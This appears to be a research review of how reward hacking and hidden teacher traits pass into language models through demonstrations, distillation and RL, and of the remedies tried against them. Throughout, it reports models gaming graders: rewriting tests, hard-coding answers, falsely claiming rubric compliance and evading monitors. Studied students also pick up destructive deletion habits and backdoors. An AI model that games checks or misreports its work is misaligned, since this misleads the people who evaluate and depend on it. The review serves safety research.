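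In the coding environment, models learned to evade even highly accurate monitors by exploiting systematic flaws in them. Monitors that gave the policy more information suppressed hacking better, but the policy also evaded them more often. An imitation loss on fixed demonstrations has no detector to evade, but it can't identify a particular attempt as cheating, and exploits may still earn reward. The two methods could complement each other, with the monitor lowering the reward for exploits and the demonstrations making honest attempts more successful.

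The second half of that combination has some indirect support. Adding easier problems to training could reduce hacking in the coding environment. One likely reason is that honest attempts succeed more often on easy problems, so the model has less to gain from cheating. Demonstrations that taught the model to solve the harder problems might have the same effect without changing the mix of tasks.

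## What a few cheating demonstrations do

Honest demonstrations may steer a model away from exploits, but teachers sometimes cheat, and developers often select demonstrations with the same kind of test that supplies the reward in RL. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) traced a small amount of cheating from a teacher's solutions into the student. All the demonstrations came in an SFT stage before RL.

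### A number puzzle with an editable test

The task comes from Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player must combine a few given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. For example, 6, 83, 96 and 10 make 57 as 83 − 96/6 − 10.

The model receives two short Python files and returns edited versions of both. `solution.py` lists the numbers and the target, with a blank for the answer. `test.py` contains the function that checks the answer. The model can solve the task honestly by filling in the blank, or cheat by changing the target or the numbers in `solution.py` or rewriting `test.py` so that it accepts any answer.

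The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward is 1 only if the answer solves the original puzzle. An attempt counts as a hack if it earns the proxy reward but not the true one. A computer can calculate both rewards exactly, so the hacking rate doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. RL used only the proxy reward and a reward for correct formatting.

### How the cheating passed the filter

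The teacher, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, wrote about 16,000 solutions. When it couldn't find an answer, it occasionally rewrote the checking function instead. Khalifa and colleagues kept every solution that passed the test, as developers commonly do. Of the 15,599 they kept, about 1.2% (roughly 190) were hacks.

Filtering by outcome removes honest failures but keeps successful cheating. If the original total was exactly 16,000, the filter discarded about 400 failed attempts and kept the 190 hacks, so about a third of the attempts that had not solved the puzzle went into the training data. The hacks came from puzzles on which the teacher was stuck, so they could teach the student to cheat specifically when it is stuck.

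Filtering by true reward would have removed all the hacks by discarding 1.2% of the data. Such filtering is easy for arithmetic, but few programming tasks have an exact check of correctness. Even when one exists, a teacher's solutions can pass it and still have flaws.

### What RL did with the contaminated start

Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With RL alone, only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle, even though the loophole was always available.

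After SFT on the contaminated set, the students still cheated in almost no attempts when RL began, but several of the previously honest models then learned to cheat, some within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80% to 90% during training. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B cheated in 96.3% of attempts when it always chose its most likely next token, and in 85.0% with ordinary random sampling.

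The same training had less effect on some students. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training may explain this, but they did not test it.

True reward fell as cheating spread in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, so these models were cheating on problems they could already solve, as the two-strategy model predicts.

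A rough calculation shows how so few examples could matter. Suppose SFT left a student cheating in 1.2% of attempts, the same share as in its data. Each update used eight attempts at each of 32 puzzles, so it would include about three hacks for RL to strengthen. A model that cheated once in 100,000 attempts would produce only one or two hacks in the whole run. If the student also cheated mainly on puzzles it couldn't solve, a hack would often be the only success among the eight attempts at a puzzle and so get the largest advantage.

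The rate of cheating before RL doesn't fully determine how soon cheating becomes common during training. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 RL runs on programming problems with exploitable tests and noted when at least half of a run's attempts became hacks. A policy that cheated more before RL sometimes took substantially longer to reach that point. Sampling more attempts per problem or putting easy problems first could make it happen sooner. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems together at the end, when few honest solutions compete with the exploit.

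### How much cheating it takes

Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of hacks in a fixed set of 2,000 demonstrations, replacing honest solutions with cheating ones. These are the approximate hacking rates that three smaller students reached during RL:

| Student | 5% hacks in the SFT data | 10% or 20% hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |

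In all three students, cheating rose sharply latest when 5% of the demonstrations were hacks. For Llama, the share of hacks affected only how soon the model reached a high cheating rate. The two Qwen models also levelled off at lower cheating rates with 5% hacks than with the other shares.

Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the share of hacks matters, not the size of the dataset. However, the number of hacks rose with the share, from 100 to 200 to 400, so this experiment can't separate the two. In the main experiment, Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% after seeing about 190 hacks among 15,599 demonstrations, but here it reached about 80% after seeing 200 among 2,000. The thousands of extra honest solutions in the main experiment probably reduced its cheating, either by making hacks a smaller share of the demonstrations or by making the student better at the puzzle. The two experiments also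 differed in the total amount of SFT, which may account for some of the gap.

Qwen2.5-3B may have benefited similarly, since it cheated about 60% of the time after RL alone but only about 19% after SFT on data that was 95% honest. That would be a rare case of mostly honest demonstrations reducing a model's use of an exploit it otherwise finds. However, the 60% comes from a final evaluation and the 19% from a training curve, and the paper reports no run of this model with entirely honest demonstrations.

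### Copying the form of the exploit

The demonstrations seem to have influenced how the students cheated as well as how often. After contaminated SFT and RL, nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's hacks rewrote the checking function, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B, trained by RL alone, hacked by changing the target, never by rewriting that function.

On the puzzle with the target 57, for instance, the 7-billion-parameter model tried a few combinations, wrote that no simple one worked, and changed the test to accept everything. The smaller model found an expression that equals 175 and changed the target to 175. Neither model found a solution, although one exists.

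This comparison is confounded because the two models differ in size as well as in whether they saw demonstrations. Training also updated all the parameters of the smaller model but only a small set of added ones in the larger. The close match between teacher and student still makes copying the most likely explanation. A better comparison would use Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which also learned to cheat by RL alone, but the breakdown of exploits covers only the other two models.

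Cheating demonstrations may mostly make a model more willing to do something it can already do, or more reliable at it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that fine-tuning on exploits generally helped models find exploits they could already find when asked to look. But two models showed some ability to replace real functionality with a mock version only after fine-tuning.

A second case suggests that a teacher can pass on an exploit without tampering with any test. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained students to answer science questions. A language-model judge scored their answers against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. The teacher saw the rubric and an instruction to maximise the score, and the students learned from its answers by SFT before RL.

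After 600 steps of RL, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the answers for mentioning the rubric or saying that they were correct. In one answer that was supposed to derive a formula, the model described the derivation it claimed to have included, stated that the answer met the rubric, and got full marks. When the researchers told the judge to give no credit for such claims, the average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

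They also tried on-policy distillation from the same teacher before RL. After RL, the search flagged only 1.7% of the answers, and the stricter judging lowered the score only from 0.894 to 0.889. This may be because the student never trained on a complete answer by the teacher, so it had fewer boasts to copy.

The researchers suggest this explanation but did not test it by removing the boasts from the SFT data. In a separate run, they left out the instruction to maximise the score when generating the teacher's answers. After RL, the model wrote outlines that earned credit without the required content. Changing the demonstrations may only have changed which exploit the model learned.

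### Removing the cheating examples

To check that the hacks in the data were responsible for the cheating, Khalifa and colleagues removed them, repeated SFT on Qwen2.5-7B and ran the same RL. Hacking stayed near zero, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition they tried with this model. Since the rest of the procedure was unchanged, this is strong evidence that about 190 cheating examples caused the model to cheat.

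The evidence that clean demonstrations prevent cheating is much weaker. They were tested only on Qwen2.5-7B, which had not learned to cheat under RL alone, so they had no exploit to suppress. Testing them on the two models that did learn to cheat without demonstrations would have been more informative.

The incentive to cheat was still present in the clean run. At a true reward of 0.78, about 22% of honest attempts still failed, while rewriting the test would have succeeded every time. The policy probably stayed honest because it almost never sampled the exploit. It might have found the exploit in a longer run or with more attempts per puzzle.

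Khalifa and colleagues tried several other remedies on the contaminated model, this time during RL. All of them brought hacking below 20%, but most damaged the model's ability to solve the puzzle:

- **Forbidding the exploit in the prompt** worked quickly, but a strict version reduced the true reward to zero and a milder one left it near 0.4.
- **Inoculation prompting** almost eliminated cheating once the request to cheat was gone, unlike in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, where much of it remained. The true reward fell early in training and only partly recovered.
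- **A penalty for detected hacks** let the true reward recover and keep rising. Larger penalties suppressed cheating better.

The penalty reduced the reward for a hack from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. In the two-strategy model, honest attempts earn more on average than hacks once the honest success rate exceeds that reduced reward, so a large penalty can work even while the student is still bad at the puzzle.

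Clean filtering requires a reliable check of correctness, but only once, on a fixed set of solutions, while a penalty requires a detector that runs on every attempt during RL. In this puzzle the detector can be simple, because every hack changes a part of the files that an honest solution does not change. Comparing the files would also catch test tampering in the bug-fixing example, but not a program that recognises the test inputs.

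### Starting with equal numbers of solutions and exploits

Moya and colleagues began with far more cheating. In their digit-replacement task, a model can satisfy the grader by copying a hint that is mostly wrong. They prepared two starting policies with different SFT mixtures, each containing as many exploits as correct solutions, and then ran the same RL on both. The last four columns give shares of the answers to test prompts:

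| Correct / exploit / rejected in SFT data | Correct before RL | Exploits before RL | Correct after RL | Exploits after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% / 40% / 20% | 31.2% | 49.2% | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| 30% / 30% / 40% | 30.5% | 39.1% | 2.2% | 97.2% |

Both policies ended up hacking almost all the time. Even before RL began, they exploited the grader more often than they solved the task, although the demonstrations were evenly split between the two. Copying a hint is probably easier to learn than making six replacements correctly.

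Both mixtures had a one-to-one ratio of honest to cheating demonstrations and differed only in their share of rejected answers, so comparing them doesn't show how that ratio affects the outcome. Moya and colleagues also caution that changing the mixture changes how later updates spread through the network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting rates.

Their artificial decision problem did vary the balance. Correctness fell from the start when half of the accepted answers were exploits, but kept rising when only 10% were. Correct answers and exploits earned exactly the same reward, so a small minority of exploits had no advantage to help it grow. In the *Countdown-Code* number puzzle, 1.2% was enough. Rewriting the test passed more reliably than honest arithmetic, so even a rare exploit could overtake honest solutions.

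The experiments fit the washing-out prediction fairly well. The amount of cheating in the demonstrations seems to affect mainly how soon a more rewarding exploit takes over. Moya and colleagues' policies needed only 320 training attempts because they were already cheating in 39% to 49% of their answers. Qwen2.5-7B started near zero and needed a longer run to reach a similar result. Llama-3.1-8B's resistance and the lower plateaus of the two small Qwen models are harder to explain this way. Those runs may have ended too early, or there may be a real limit on how far cheating spreads.

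Training can also reverse a bad start if it includes information about correctness. When Moya and colleagues audited every accepted answer and used the results to discourage exploits, the policy from the second mixture reached 97.2% correct. Auditing a quarter of accepted answers, about 72 per run, still gave 95.2%.

### Effects on other behaviour

Cheating on the number puzzle spread to ordinary programming. Khalifa and colleagues tested three of their models on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, showing them up to three tests per task and hiding the rest. Another language model flagged solutions written only to pass the visible tests. Its labels agreed reasonably well with human annotators' labels.

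Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the flagged share rose from 3% in the original Qwen2.5-7B to 38% after contaminated SFT and RL, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Qwen3-8B was at 3% after SFT and 17% after RL, so most of its increase came from RL. On harder problems from LeetCode, a programming-practice site, the final rates were 10% to 14%.

The models now hard-coded the expected answers instead of rewriting the test. One model, asked for a number's largest divisor smaller than itself, wrote code that always returned 1 because both visible tests expected 1. Penalizing hacks on the number puzzle reduced Qwen2.5-7B's hacking rate on HumanEval from 38% to as low as 15%, which supports a link between the two behaviours.

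Other researchers have used demonstrations that are mostly or entirely hacks and looked for effects outside programming. Taylor and colleagues built *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) from harmless tasks whose instructions reveal a flawed grading method. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) gives the example of a thank-you note scored by counting phrases such as "grateful". Taylor and colleagues concluded that learning to hack such tasks can lead to misaligned behaviour elsewhere.

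Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a narrower effect from coding hacks. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 solutions that modified unit tests, skipped them, or hard-coded the expected answers. The model gave no malicious or illegal advice on their main set of 44 questions. But compared with a model trained on honest solutions, it more often claimed results from tools it didn't have, removed safety checks that got in the way of its task, and invented facts about events after its training data ended.

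A version of o3-mini that had discovered test hacking on its own during RL showed the first two of these effects but not the third, so cheating can affect other behaviour even without demonstrations. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov likewise found that hacking learned through RL carried over to new coding environments and made models seek reward more, but didn't lead to the most serious kinds of misconduct. However, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) found some serious cases in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The highest overall rates of misconduct in that paper came from some of the runs where models had first trained on synthetic documents.

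Teaching a model broad misconduct seems to take much more bad data than teaching it an exploit. When Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples, malicious answers to unrelated questions appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, or 75% of the code was insecure. One likely reason is that they used SFT alone. The 1.2% of hacks in *Countdown-Code* also had little visible effect after SFT, and hacking became a serious problem only when RL rewarded it. Broad misconduct was also easy to reverse. In a model trained on insecure code, 35 small training steps on secure code almost eliminated it.

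Good conduct taught before RL can also carry over, with a similar limit. Khursheed and colleagues trained a 20-billion-parameter model to follow written rules, including one against gaming evaluations, using documents about the rules, example answers and RL. They then ran a second round of RL in coding environments that rewarded hacking. The model still learned to cheat on programming tasks. On the text tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*, which were unlike anything in the second round, it cheated about half as often as a model without the earlier training.

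## Teacher flaws that survive filtering

Khalifa and colleagues kept Qwen2.5-7B from hacking by removing about 190 visible hacks from its demonstrations. Removing examples of a flaw works only if the student can't learn the flaw without them. Since 2025, several groups have found that students can pick up a teacher's habits from data that contain no examples of those habits. Most of these experiments used distillation without RL.

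### A trait in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, replicated it with this procedure:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves some animal, such as cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards any completion that contains anything except numbers and separators.
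4. A student that starts from the same base model, without the system prompt, trains on the numbers by SFT. It then answers questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

The student often names the teacher's animal. In one setting, training on 10,000 number lists raised the share of answers naming a wolf from 8.9% to 50.4%.

The effect seems to need a shared base model. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls passed between copies of one model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern with a skill. They taught a Qwen model to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated instructions. A student with the same base model improved at counting from 27.3% to 44.1%. A student with a different base model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control, although training Nemotron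 directly on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%.

A short calculation suggests why the starting point matters. Let *θ* be the shared starting parameters and *θ* + *Δ* the teacher's, where *Δ* is a small change that produced the trait. On the number prompts, the outputs of teacher and student differ by roughly *JΔ*, where the matrix *J* records how each output responds to each parameter. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by *ηJ*ᵀ*JΔ*, where *η* is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

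*Δ*ᵀ(*ηJ*ᵀ*JΔ*) = *η*‖*JΔ*‖²

which can't be negative. Whatever the prompts are about, a small imitation step moves the student partly towards the teacher's parameters, or at worst sideways. A student with a different base model has no common *θ*, so the argument doesn't apply to it. The calculation gives only a direction, though, and doesn't guarantee that the student moves far enough to change its favourite animal.

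### Why reading the examples doesn't help

Much of the signal is in *divergence tokens*, the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that, in earlier work, leaving these tokens out of the training loss mostly removed the effect.

An experiment in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) used even less of the teacher's text. The researchers counted how often each number came first in the teacher's completions, then replaced every number in the training data with an independent draw from those counts. Small student models with 160 million parameters still showed 40% to 92% of the original effect, so much of the trait had passed through a shift in how often each number appeared. A filter that checks one example at a time can't detect this shift, because every example looks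 ordinary.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns a *steering vector*, a fixed direction added to its internal activations that imitates the teacher's system prompt. This account may explain simple preferences better than skills. When Dubiński and colleagues optimised such a vector directly for letter counting, the model using it got no answers right for counts above the range in the vector's training data, while their best student got 11.1% of those right.

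The student may also acquire a trait slightly different from the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), teachers with a favourite colour sometimes shifted students more towards a related colour than towards the teacher's favourite. A developer who tests a student only for the teacher's known flaw could miss a related one.

### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. The effect was strongest at intermediate matrix sizes and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. The student that named a wolf in 50.4% of answers did so in only 12.9% when they removed the default system prompt it had trained with. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

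This result comes from experiments with number lists and harmless preferences, so training all the weights may not be a simple safeguard for other data or traits. Other kinds of data have passed on traits to Llama 3.1, as in the experiment with software agents described below.

### From favourite animals to cheating

Dubiński and colleagues also tested a habit of cheating. Their teacher played chess against a program that it could beat only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the board. They added a steering vector that made the teacher try this in nearly every game, then had it write number lists. They trained three students on 100,000 of these lists to match the teacher's next-token probabilities.

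The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games on average, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on numbers from an unmodified teacher, or from teachers with random steering vectors, tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers did not by itself cause the cheating. Each student played only 64 games, but all three tried to cheat in at least half of them.

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, used data closer to ordinary demonstrations. They trained a Llama 3.1 teacher on 150 tasks where deleting a file or account was the right response. The teacher then wrote plans for safe tasks, such as producing reports, and a filter dropped every plan that mentioned deletion or anything similar. They then trained students with the same base model on the remaining plans.

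The researchers tested the students on ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file. They also trained a control student from a teacher that had learned the same 150 tasks with reversible actions instead of destructive ones.

| Measure | Original model | Control student | Student of the deleting teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive first action, one-turn plan | 1.2% | 6.9% | 35.5% |
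| Destructive first action, after a chance to investigate | 3.2% | 4.9% | 24.9% |
| Episodes that ended with something destroyed | 6.4% | 11.2% | 33.9% |

The three students' one-turn results varied widely, at 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. The students mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to delete, so the training had changed what they did by default.

The filter may have helped pass on the habit. It removed between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans but at most 3 of 400 from each control teacher, so the selection of surviving tasks could itself carry information. Dang and colleagues then had a language model check the remaining plans for any hint of destruction. This check removed one of 1,200 plans, and the habit still passed to the students.

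### Correct science answers from a harmful teacher

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) asked whether correct answers to ordinary questions can pass on a teacher's attitude to harm. They made two variants of Qwen3-32B using 22 short scenarios, each ending in a choice. One learned to accept a risk of harm to people for the sake of its objective, and the other learned to avoid that risk. Both remained about as capable as the original.

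The variants and the original then answered science and technical questions that had nothing to do with safety. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version could answer correctly, and used one correct answer per teacher. Each set of answers trained students from other base models. The table shows how often teachers and students avoided the harmful option in workplace scenarios where it would have served their objective:

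| Source of the answers | Teacher | Qwen2.5-7B student | Granite-4.1-8B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-accepting teacher | 24.9% | 31.0% | 28.1% |
| Original teacher | 50.6% | 45.6% | 44.7% |
| Harm-avoiding teacher | 56.3% | 58.7% | 51.5% |

The students also got better at the kind of questions they had trained on, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have considered the training a success. A third student, Ministral-8B, showed the same order. The effect was weaker with variants of a Mistral teacher, and Granite students of those teachers barely differed. The effect was also fairly specific, since willingness to comply with harmful requests did not change consistently.

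This result may be consistent with the failure of number lists across base models. Numbers carry little meaning that different models share, while the wording of an explanation may influence any model that reads English. About 2% of the tokens were divergence tokens, and many were ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving the divergence tokens out of the loss reduced the gap between the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting students by 59% for Granite and 29% for Qwen. Leaving out the same number of random tokens did not help.

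Tang and Yen tried other remedies. Having a different model paraphrase every answer changed the size of the gap but never removed it. Training on preference pairs after distillation made all the tested students more cautious, but the choice of teacher still mattered. Harm avoidance reached 39.3% in the Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher, compared with 52.1% in the student of the original teacher. Safety training by SFT instead cut harm avoidance to below 8% in every student.

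The teacher's attitude toward harm also transferred to students in on-policy distillation, even though the students wrote all the text and the teacher only scored it. Granite avoided harm in 33.4% of scenarios with the harm-accepting teacher and 42.5% with the harm-avoiding one.

### Broad knowledge and triggered behaviour

Some flaws pass more easily than others. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared teachers that had trained on a benchmark with teachers that had a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that made them refuse any request containing a trigger. The benchmark was either GPQA (difficult science questions) or ARC-Challenge (school science questions).

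Students trained either on number lists or on answers to general instructions. In each case they learned from the teacher's sampled text or from its full next-token probabilities. These are averages over four students, in per cent:

| Training data | GPQA accuracy | ARC accuracy | Refusals with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3 | 72.7 | 0.8 |
| Numbers, sampled text | 29.4 | 75.1 | 1.1 |
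| Numbers, probabilities | 28.2 | 74.7 | 5.0 |
| General answers, sampled text | 31.1 | 75.9 | 1.1 |
| General answers, probabilities | 31.1 | 75.2 | 57.5 |

The backdoored teachers refused at least 99% of triggered requests. Students trained on the teachers' sampled text picked up almost none of this behavior, but training on the teachers' probabilities for general answers transferred much of it, up to 85.5% in one student.

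The evidence for the benchmark gains is weaker. The smallest student's GPQA score rose by 3.5 points with number lists from a teacher trained on GPQA and by 2.0 points with lists from a teacher that wasn't, a difference of about three questions. The same comparison on ARC gave a clearer gap of 8.9 points, but the two Gemma students hardly improved on ARC.

Mansurov and colleagues suggest that benchmark training changes a teacher's predictions at many positions, while a backdoor leaves them nearly unchanged wherever the trigger is absent. Sampled text would then contain little trace of the backdoor, which fits the other experiments. Dubiński and colleagues passed on a rule to answer in French after a female name, but doing so with sampled numbers took 4.5 million lists, 50 times as many as with probabilities, and the rate of French answers peaked at 17%. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher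 to delete things only after a trigger phrase, and its students inherited none of this behavior, though the teacher had learned the rule imperfectly.

A teacher model that tampers with tests only when it is stuck has a conditional habit of this kind. Training a student on the teacher's sampled solutions to problems it can solve might therefore pass on little of the habit, while training on the teacher's probabilities could pass on more. These experiments did not test that case, and being stuck is a much vaguer trigger than a fixed phrase.

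### Copying a reward hacker's honest work

Suppose a developer has trained a model by RL in many cheaply built environments, some of which allow cheating, and the model is now capable but cheats. One proposal is to run the model only on tasks where the developer can confirm that it behaved honestly, then train a fresh copy of the base model to imitate those attempts.

The main argument for this is that imitation needs far fewer attempts than RL, so the developer could check each one carefully, perhaps using a few well-protected environments. The new model would gain much of the old one's skill without ever being rewarded for cheating.

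The obvious objection is that the fresh student may pick up its teacher's flaws through subliminal learning, since both have the same base model. If training on lists of numbers can pass on a habit of cheating at chess, training on honest programs written by a model that often cheats might pass on test tampering.

An experiment in *training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* comes close to this proposal. GPT-4o-mini received programming problems that each included one incorrect test, and a system prompt told it to pass the tests even if this meant writing a special case for the incorrect one. It wrote such a special case in 28% of its answers. The researchers kept only the honest answers, checked by a language model and by hand, and trained GPT-4o-mini on them without the system prompt.

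On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated significantly more than the original. Training on the same answers with the system prompt left in place made it cheat less. The procedure is recontextualization with the opposite instruction.

Part of the cause was visible in the model's reasoning, which was included in the answers. Although the final programs were honest, 32% of the reasoning texts stated an intention to pass the tests. The answers also increased cheating in GPT-4o, a different model, which suggests that the effect was not purely subliminal. A developer who tries the proposal should therefore check the reasoning as well as the result.

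The experiment doesn't rule out the proposal. Its teacher was following an instruction to cheat, while the proposal concerns a model that learned to cheat through RL. The training set also had only 146 examples. The same data reduced cheating in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. Similarly, a copy could cheat less than its teacher but still more than the base model.

### Choosing and checking a teacher

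**A teacher from another model family** removes the shared starting point, which was enough to stop the transfer in the number and letter-counting experiments. It is less reliable for ordinary text. Tang and Yen's Granite students copied their teacher's attitude to harm even though the teacher came from a different family. When Dang and colleagues trained three Qwen students on plans by the deletion-prone Llama teacher, the average rate of destructive first actions rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, although it fell to 3.6% for one student. Using a different family probably reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

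**Checking true success** is still worthwhile because it removes cheating that changes the result. In *Countdown-Code*, a filter that used only the proxy reward let through the 1.2% of hacks. Checking true success couldn't have helped in Tang and Yen's experiment, where every answer was correct.

Dang and colleagues recommend testing how both teacher and student behave in ambiguous situations. To check for exploits, a developer could run both in an environment with a known loophole and count how often they use it. The tests should include prompts from training as well as others, since the preference for wolves nearly vanished under a different prompt. Tests could also miss a conditional habit if they never create the condition that triggers it.

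*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* instead examines how training changed the student's parameters. It compares this change with directions that represent particular words in the base model, and can identify acquired traits without seeing the training data. This could help a developer who doesn't know which flaw to test for, though a habit such as test tampering may be harder to express as a single word.

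**Using several teachers** might dilute a flaw that only one of them has, but the evidence is weak. Tang and Yen found that replacing answers from the harm-accepting teacher with answers from the original one made students avoid harm more, without significantly changing accuracy. But teachers that learned in similar leaky environments may all have the same flaw, which mixing them would not dilute.

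**Readable instructions** let developers use what a teacher has learned without training on its text. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026), a strong language model repeatedly rewrote a weaker model's system prompt to earn more reward. In some runs, the strong model also saw attempts by a teacher that had learned the task through RL, so it could turn the teacher's strategies into written instructions. A developer can read these instructions and delete the unwanted ones.

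The three test environments rewarded the model for following planted wrong hints, agreeing with trusting users' delusions, and hiding flaws in an answer. Prompts that made the model exploit these rewards often described the exploit openly. Deleting those descriptions reduced hacking and raised the true reward.

This is promising, but Biddulph and Carroll's results for edited prompts come from runs without a teacher, and the editing model knew which exploit to remove. In two of the three environments, no prompt fully matched RL. The exploits were also simple enough to carry out without reasoning. A prompt may leave out a bad habit that the model already has, since the model would do it unprompted.

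A developer could also have the original model write demonstrations under the edited instructions. This would avoid copying the hacking teacher's word choices, because the teacher would write none of the text. Biddulph and Carroll did not test this.

### When demonstrations are a small part of each batch

Mixed-policy training often uses one teacher demonstration for every seven of the student's own rollouts. It is unclear whether those rollouts would dilute a teacher's hidden flaw or RL would amplify it. The distillation experiments above can't answer this because the flawed teacher usually supplied all the training data.

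The student's rollouts may not dilute a flaw in the demonstrations, even though they make up seven eighths of the text, because they come from the current student, which may already have acquired some of the flaw. RL pushes against the flaw only if the flaw lowers the reward. If it doesn't affect the reward, the demonstrations can keep strengthening it while the rollouts do not consistently counteract it. Replaying answers from the original model, as Zhao and colleagues did to limit the spread of hacking, would counteract it.

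A flaw that raises the reward is more dangerous. If demonstrations that contain no tampering still raised the student's tampering rate from 0.1% to 1%, then by Rad and colleagues' equation for GRPO, tampering would reach half of all attempts about nine times sooner. So a hidden influence too weak to notice after distillation could matter a great deal after RL. In Cui and colleagues' on-policy distillation runs, repetitive answers were also rare before training and then spread, although those runs involved neither a leaky test nor a hidden trait.

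Hidden traits can also enter through the grader. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained students with GRPO to write lists of numbers or invented words. The reward was the probability that a judge model gave to each list. The judge was a copy of the student's base model with a preference for one animal, and the student never saw any text the judge had written.

The student's preference shifted detectably towards the judge's animal, compared with a run whose judge preferred a different animal, in 17 of 46 usable combinations of student, judge, kind of list and pair of animals. The shifts were small, changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family than the student. Students trained entirely on their own rollouts can therefore still acquire a hidden trait, and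 replacing a flawed teacher would not help if a copy of it also served as the judge.

Mixed-policy training may also favor hidden traits because demonstrations and rollouts normally share the same prompts and tools. A trait that appears only in the context where the student learned it would therefore be active during RL, when it can affect the reward.

A useful experiment would compare a teacher that cheats on other tasks with a matched honest one. In each run, equally correct demonstrations from one of the teachers would make up one eighth of every RL batch. Running the comparison in a sound environment would test whether RL dilutes the teacher's tendency to cheat, and repeating it in an environment where cheating can earn reward would test whether RL amplifies it.
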